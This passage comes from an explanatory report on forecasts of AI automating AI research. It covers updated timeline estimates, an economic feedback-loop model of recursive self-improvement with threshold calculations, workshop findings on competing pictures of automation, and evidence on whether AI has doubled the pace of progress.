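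The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier than April's medians, which were mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Brendan Halstead, who coauthored the update, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. This is lower than the model's 70%, partly to allow for unknown difficulties. The forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a pause or new regulation would not show that the model was wrong.

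Halstead also mentions unpublished results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgment. This result could weaken the case for a lasting human advantage, but the test used verifiable tasks, so it may not cover the choices that are hardest to score.

The AI Futures Project has also graded the original scenario. In April 2026 it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. In August it raised the estimate to 70% to 90%. Part of the increase may come from changes to the grading, since the August version dropped some of the oldest predictions. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

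The project considers the scenario's account of coding in early 2026 very accurate. The scenario was wrong about how much attention the public would give AI and about China, which doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects as described. The forecasters also now think they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began. Lifland now thinks 2030, the later date he chose to allow for unknown difficulties, looks more accurate so far than his model's December 2028.

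## How much automation speeds up progress: the Elasticity Institute's model

Even if AI does all of a company's coding, how much faster research progresses depends on the work that remains. Amdahl's law, which Lambert used to argue that extra agents bring diminishing returns, describes this relationship. Suppose agents make 80% of the research work ten times as fast and the other 20% takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 8 + 20 = 28 days, so research would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast agents, the project would take 20 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of five.

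The law assumes that each project needs as much slow work as before, but people can sometimes replace slow work with automated work. For example, a team that can't tell which of ten ideas is best could have agents test all ten. The table shows the same 80/20 split under three assumptions.

| Can automated work replace the slow part? | Speed-up if agents are 10 times as fast | If 100 times as fast | Limit |
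|---|---|---|---|
| No (Amdahl's law) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Partly | 6.3 | 40 | None |
| Completely | 8.2 | 80 | None |

The middle row uses a standard economics formula in which a 1% increase in automated work always raises output by 0.8%, so the speed-up is 10^0.8 or 100^0.8.

It is unclear which row fits AI research. Small experiments can't fully replace a full-size training run, and nobody knows how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. The second question matters because OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and 10% on final training runs, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An attempt to measure the trade-off from price changes was inconclusive.

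### Progress as a feedback loop

Amdahl's law describes a single speed-up, but faster research also produces better AI, which can speed up research again. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues at the Elasticity Institute wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to work out when this loop could sustain itself.

They draw the research process as a graph. An arrow from one quantity to another means that the first helps to produce the second. The strength of an arrow is its elasticity, the percentage by which the output changes when the input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. The main loop has three quantities:

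- Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability.
- Capability (C) rises with algorithmic efficiency and with training compute.
- The rate of improvement (Ȧ) is how much efficiency researchers and AI systems add per year.

Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which helps to find further improvements. The strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8%, the loop has a strength of 0.4. A second loop runs directly from A to Ȧ, because past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find. With the amounts of human labour and computing held fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

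ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A) > 1

where ε(Y, X) is the elasticity of Y with respect to X. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of efficiency is Ȧ/A. If A rises by 1% and Ȧ rises by more than 1%, the growth rate goes up.

Clark's forecast of AI research without people could come true without a runaway acceleration. If the difficulty of finding improvements rises quickly enough, progress could slow down even at a company where AI does all the research.

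### Where decomposition enters the model

In one version of the model, Cunningham and colleagues divide algorithmic efficiency into two parts and let AI improve only one. Suppose training has two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and agents make one of them ten times as efficient. The total compute required falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, a 1.8-fold gain in overall efficiency. Further improvements to that process can never raise the overall gain above twofold. At first, a 1% improvement in the automated part raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%, but after the tenfold gain, the same improvement adds only 0.09%. The feedback loop depends on these overall gains, so it becomes much weaker too. Growth therefore speeds up only temporarily unless AI also learns to improve the other part.

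The spurt can also end because the automated part reaches a ceiling. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

The costs add in this example, but if the gains from the two parts multiplied, the link could stay as strong. The model's prediction therefore depends on how much of the work agents can do and on how the parts combine. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making inference more efficient, and less with architectures, where checking takes many.

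Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability enters the feedback loop. AI could therefore speed up AI research while having much less effect elsewhere, and they consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration.

This distinction doesn't settle whether benchmark skill is enough for research, because the model defines narrow capability as whatever improves algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that agents may be good at improvements that benchmarks capture but poor at major breakthroughs. To represent that, they would have to combine the version that has two kinds of capability with the version that has two kinds of algorithm, which they leave for future work. They add that a narrow system could still discover something with broad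 effects, such as a way to learn from far less data.

### Are the loops strong enough?

To put numbers into the model, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1.

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They set it to 1, because both seem to have roughly tripled each year.
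2. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. This means that 2.7 times as much effective compute adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.
3. The response of research effort to capability is unknown.

The third factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

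The decomposition question bears most directly on this unknown factor, which converts benchmark points into research. The more of frontier research consists of benchmark-like tasks, the larger the factor should be.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI coding tools. In April, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain, which over 16 points is 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points, so the loops seem too weak to sustain themselves, although they are probably getting stronger.

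The threshold is sensitive to the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of algorithmic progress, which give very different results with everything else unchanged.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 42% |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 15% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's recent guess) | 7% |

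A gain of 9% per point would be enough under the tenfold estimate, but that figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think staff overstated the fourfold gain, and faster labour speeds up only part of research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a true fourfold acceleration of labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Over 16 points, that is about 3.5% per point, below every threshold in the table.

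Spending provides another check, because if a company divides its budget efficiently, the elasticity of research with respect to an input equals that input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that imply a one-point gain in ECI is equivalent to running 16% to 35% more copies of an agent. At 35%, running agents would have to account for about half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold, and at 16%, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. OpenAI reported in July that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues think the agents' share of total spending is probably still low.

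The loops therefore probably aren't self-sustaining yet, but the uncertainty is large. The calculation also leaves out the slower loop in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more compute.

### What companies could measure

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A company could test whether researchers and compute can replace each other by giving teams random amounts of both. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one would help little but doubling both would help a lot, neither can easily replace the other.

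In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics, including the time researchers spend on each activity, AI's role in major decisions and the rate of defects in AI-generated work. They recommend comparing people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same tasks. They warn that benchmark scores may show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

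### Why the same evidence supports opposite forecasts

Better measurements might not settle the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025, with participants including Greenblatt and Sayash Kapoor, a coauthor of the shadow evaluations. The participants often talked past each other because they had four different pictures of automation in mind. Three of these correspond fairly well to cases in the Elasticity Institute's model.

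| Picture | What happens | In terms of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more and more of the research, and each gain speeds up the next | The loops stay above 1 |
| Fizzle | Automation continues, but its results are too small to drive further gains | The loops stay below 1 |
| Amdahl's law | AI can't automate some tasks, which then limit progress | The link from automated work to overall progress weakens |
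| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | The model has no new kinds of work |

Each side can explain away evidence against it. At the time of the workshop, AI models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer. Similarly, one side can see a rising share of automated tasks as growing momentum, and the other can respond that AI may only be using up the tasks that are easiest to define and check.

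Participants still agreed that better indicators would be valuable. The report highlights six as especially valuable: performance on long tasks, performance on messy tasks, the ability to learn while working, the size and sophistication of the tasks that companies delegate, the pace of AI research, and researchers' own impressions. Tracking whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work could also help distinguish the Amdahl picture from the expanding pie.

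Toner and colleagues also describe a ladder of research skills that runs from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, though InnovationEval has since begun to test the ideas rung. They suggest watching how quickly AI climbs the ladder, but warn that there may be little evidence about the top until shortly before full automation.

### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

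Anthropic has published a more direct test. According to Redwood Research, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also requires that AI be the cause.

Progress sped up with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post on the release, reports that Anthropic found the recent slope of its models' ECI scores to be 1.86 to 4.28 times the earlier slope. The post also estimates from Anthropic's graph that Mythos Preview scored eight points higher than a model released two months earlier, an improvement that used to take about six months.

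Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and in daily use the model didn't seem close to replacing researchers and engineers. This is evidence against a doubling caused by AI, but knowing who had an idea doesn't show how much time AI saved. If agents made every experiment faster, people could still have all the ideas and test them sooner.

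Survey data give a rough cross-check. In the LessWrong discussion of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a participant cites an average productivity gain of 2.52x reported by 16 Anthropic staff who used the earlier model, Opus 4.6. A rise from 2.52x to 4x over eight ECI points is about 6% per point, again below the 15% threshold. However, 16 respondents are too few to show whether the response is rising.

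The speed of progress is also a poor guide to whether the feedback can sustain itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the feedback with the ratio

R = χa/σ

where a is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements reinforce themselves when R is above 1. More staff or compute can make progress fast without changing R. Integration enters through χ, because agents can produce many good results that never make it into the next model.

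A self-reinforcing process can also be hard to see at first. If R is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next model, the effect of a small gain takes at least about ten months to double, however productive the researchers are. Studying one company isn't enough either. Burtsev shows that if companies learn from each other's improvements, the industry can pass the threshold while each company alone stays below it.

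Anthropic still referred to the acceleration threshold in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi notes that the definition of its AI research threshold had changed, and expects companies to revise thresholds when a model crosses them in a way that seems harmless. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic described high-stakes risks from misalignment as low when it released the two models on 9 November. Misalignment is a separate question from acceleration, since a well-behaved model can also speed up research.

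METR's inside review that month is more relevant. It found that AI had probably caused most of a recent acceleration, which suggests that Anthropic's April explanation no longer applies to its newer models. But the acceleration could still be less than a doubling, and it could fade once agents have found the easier improvements.
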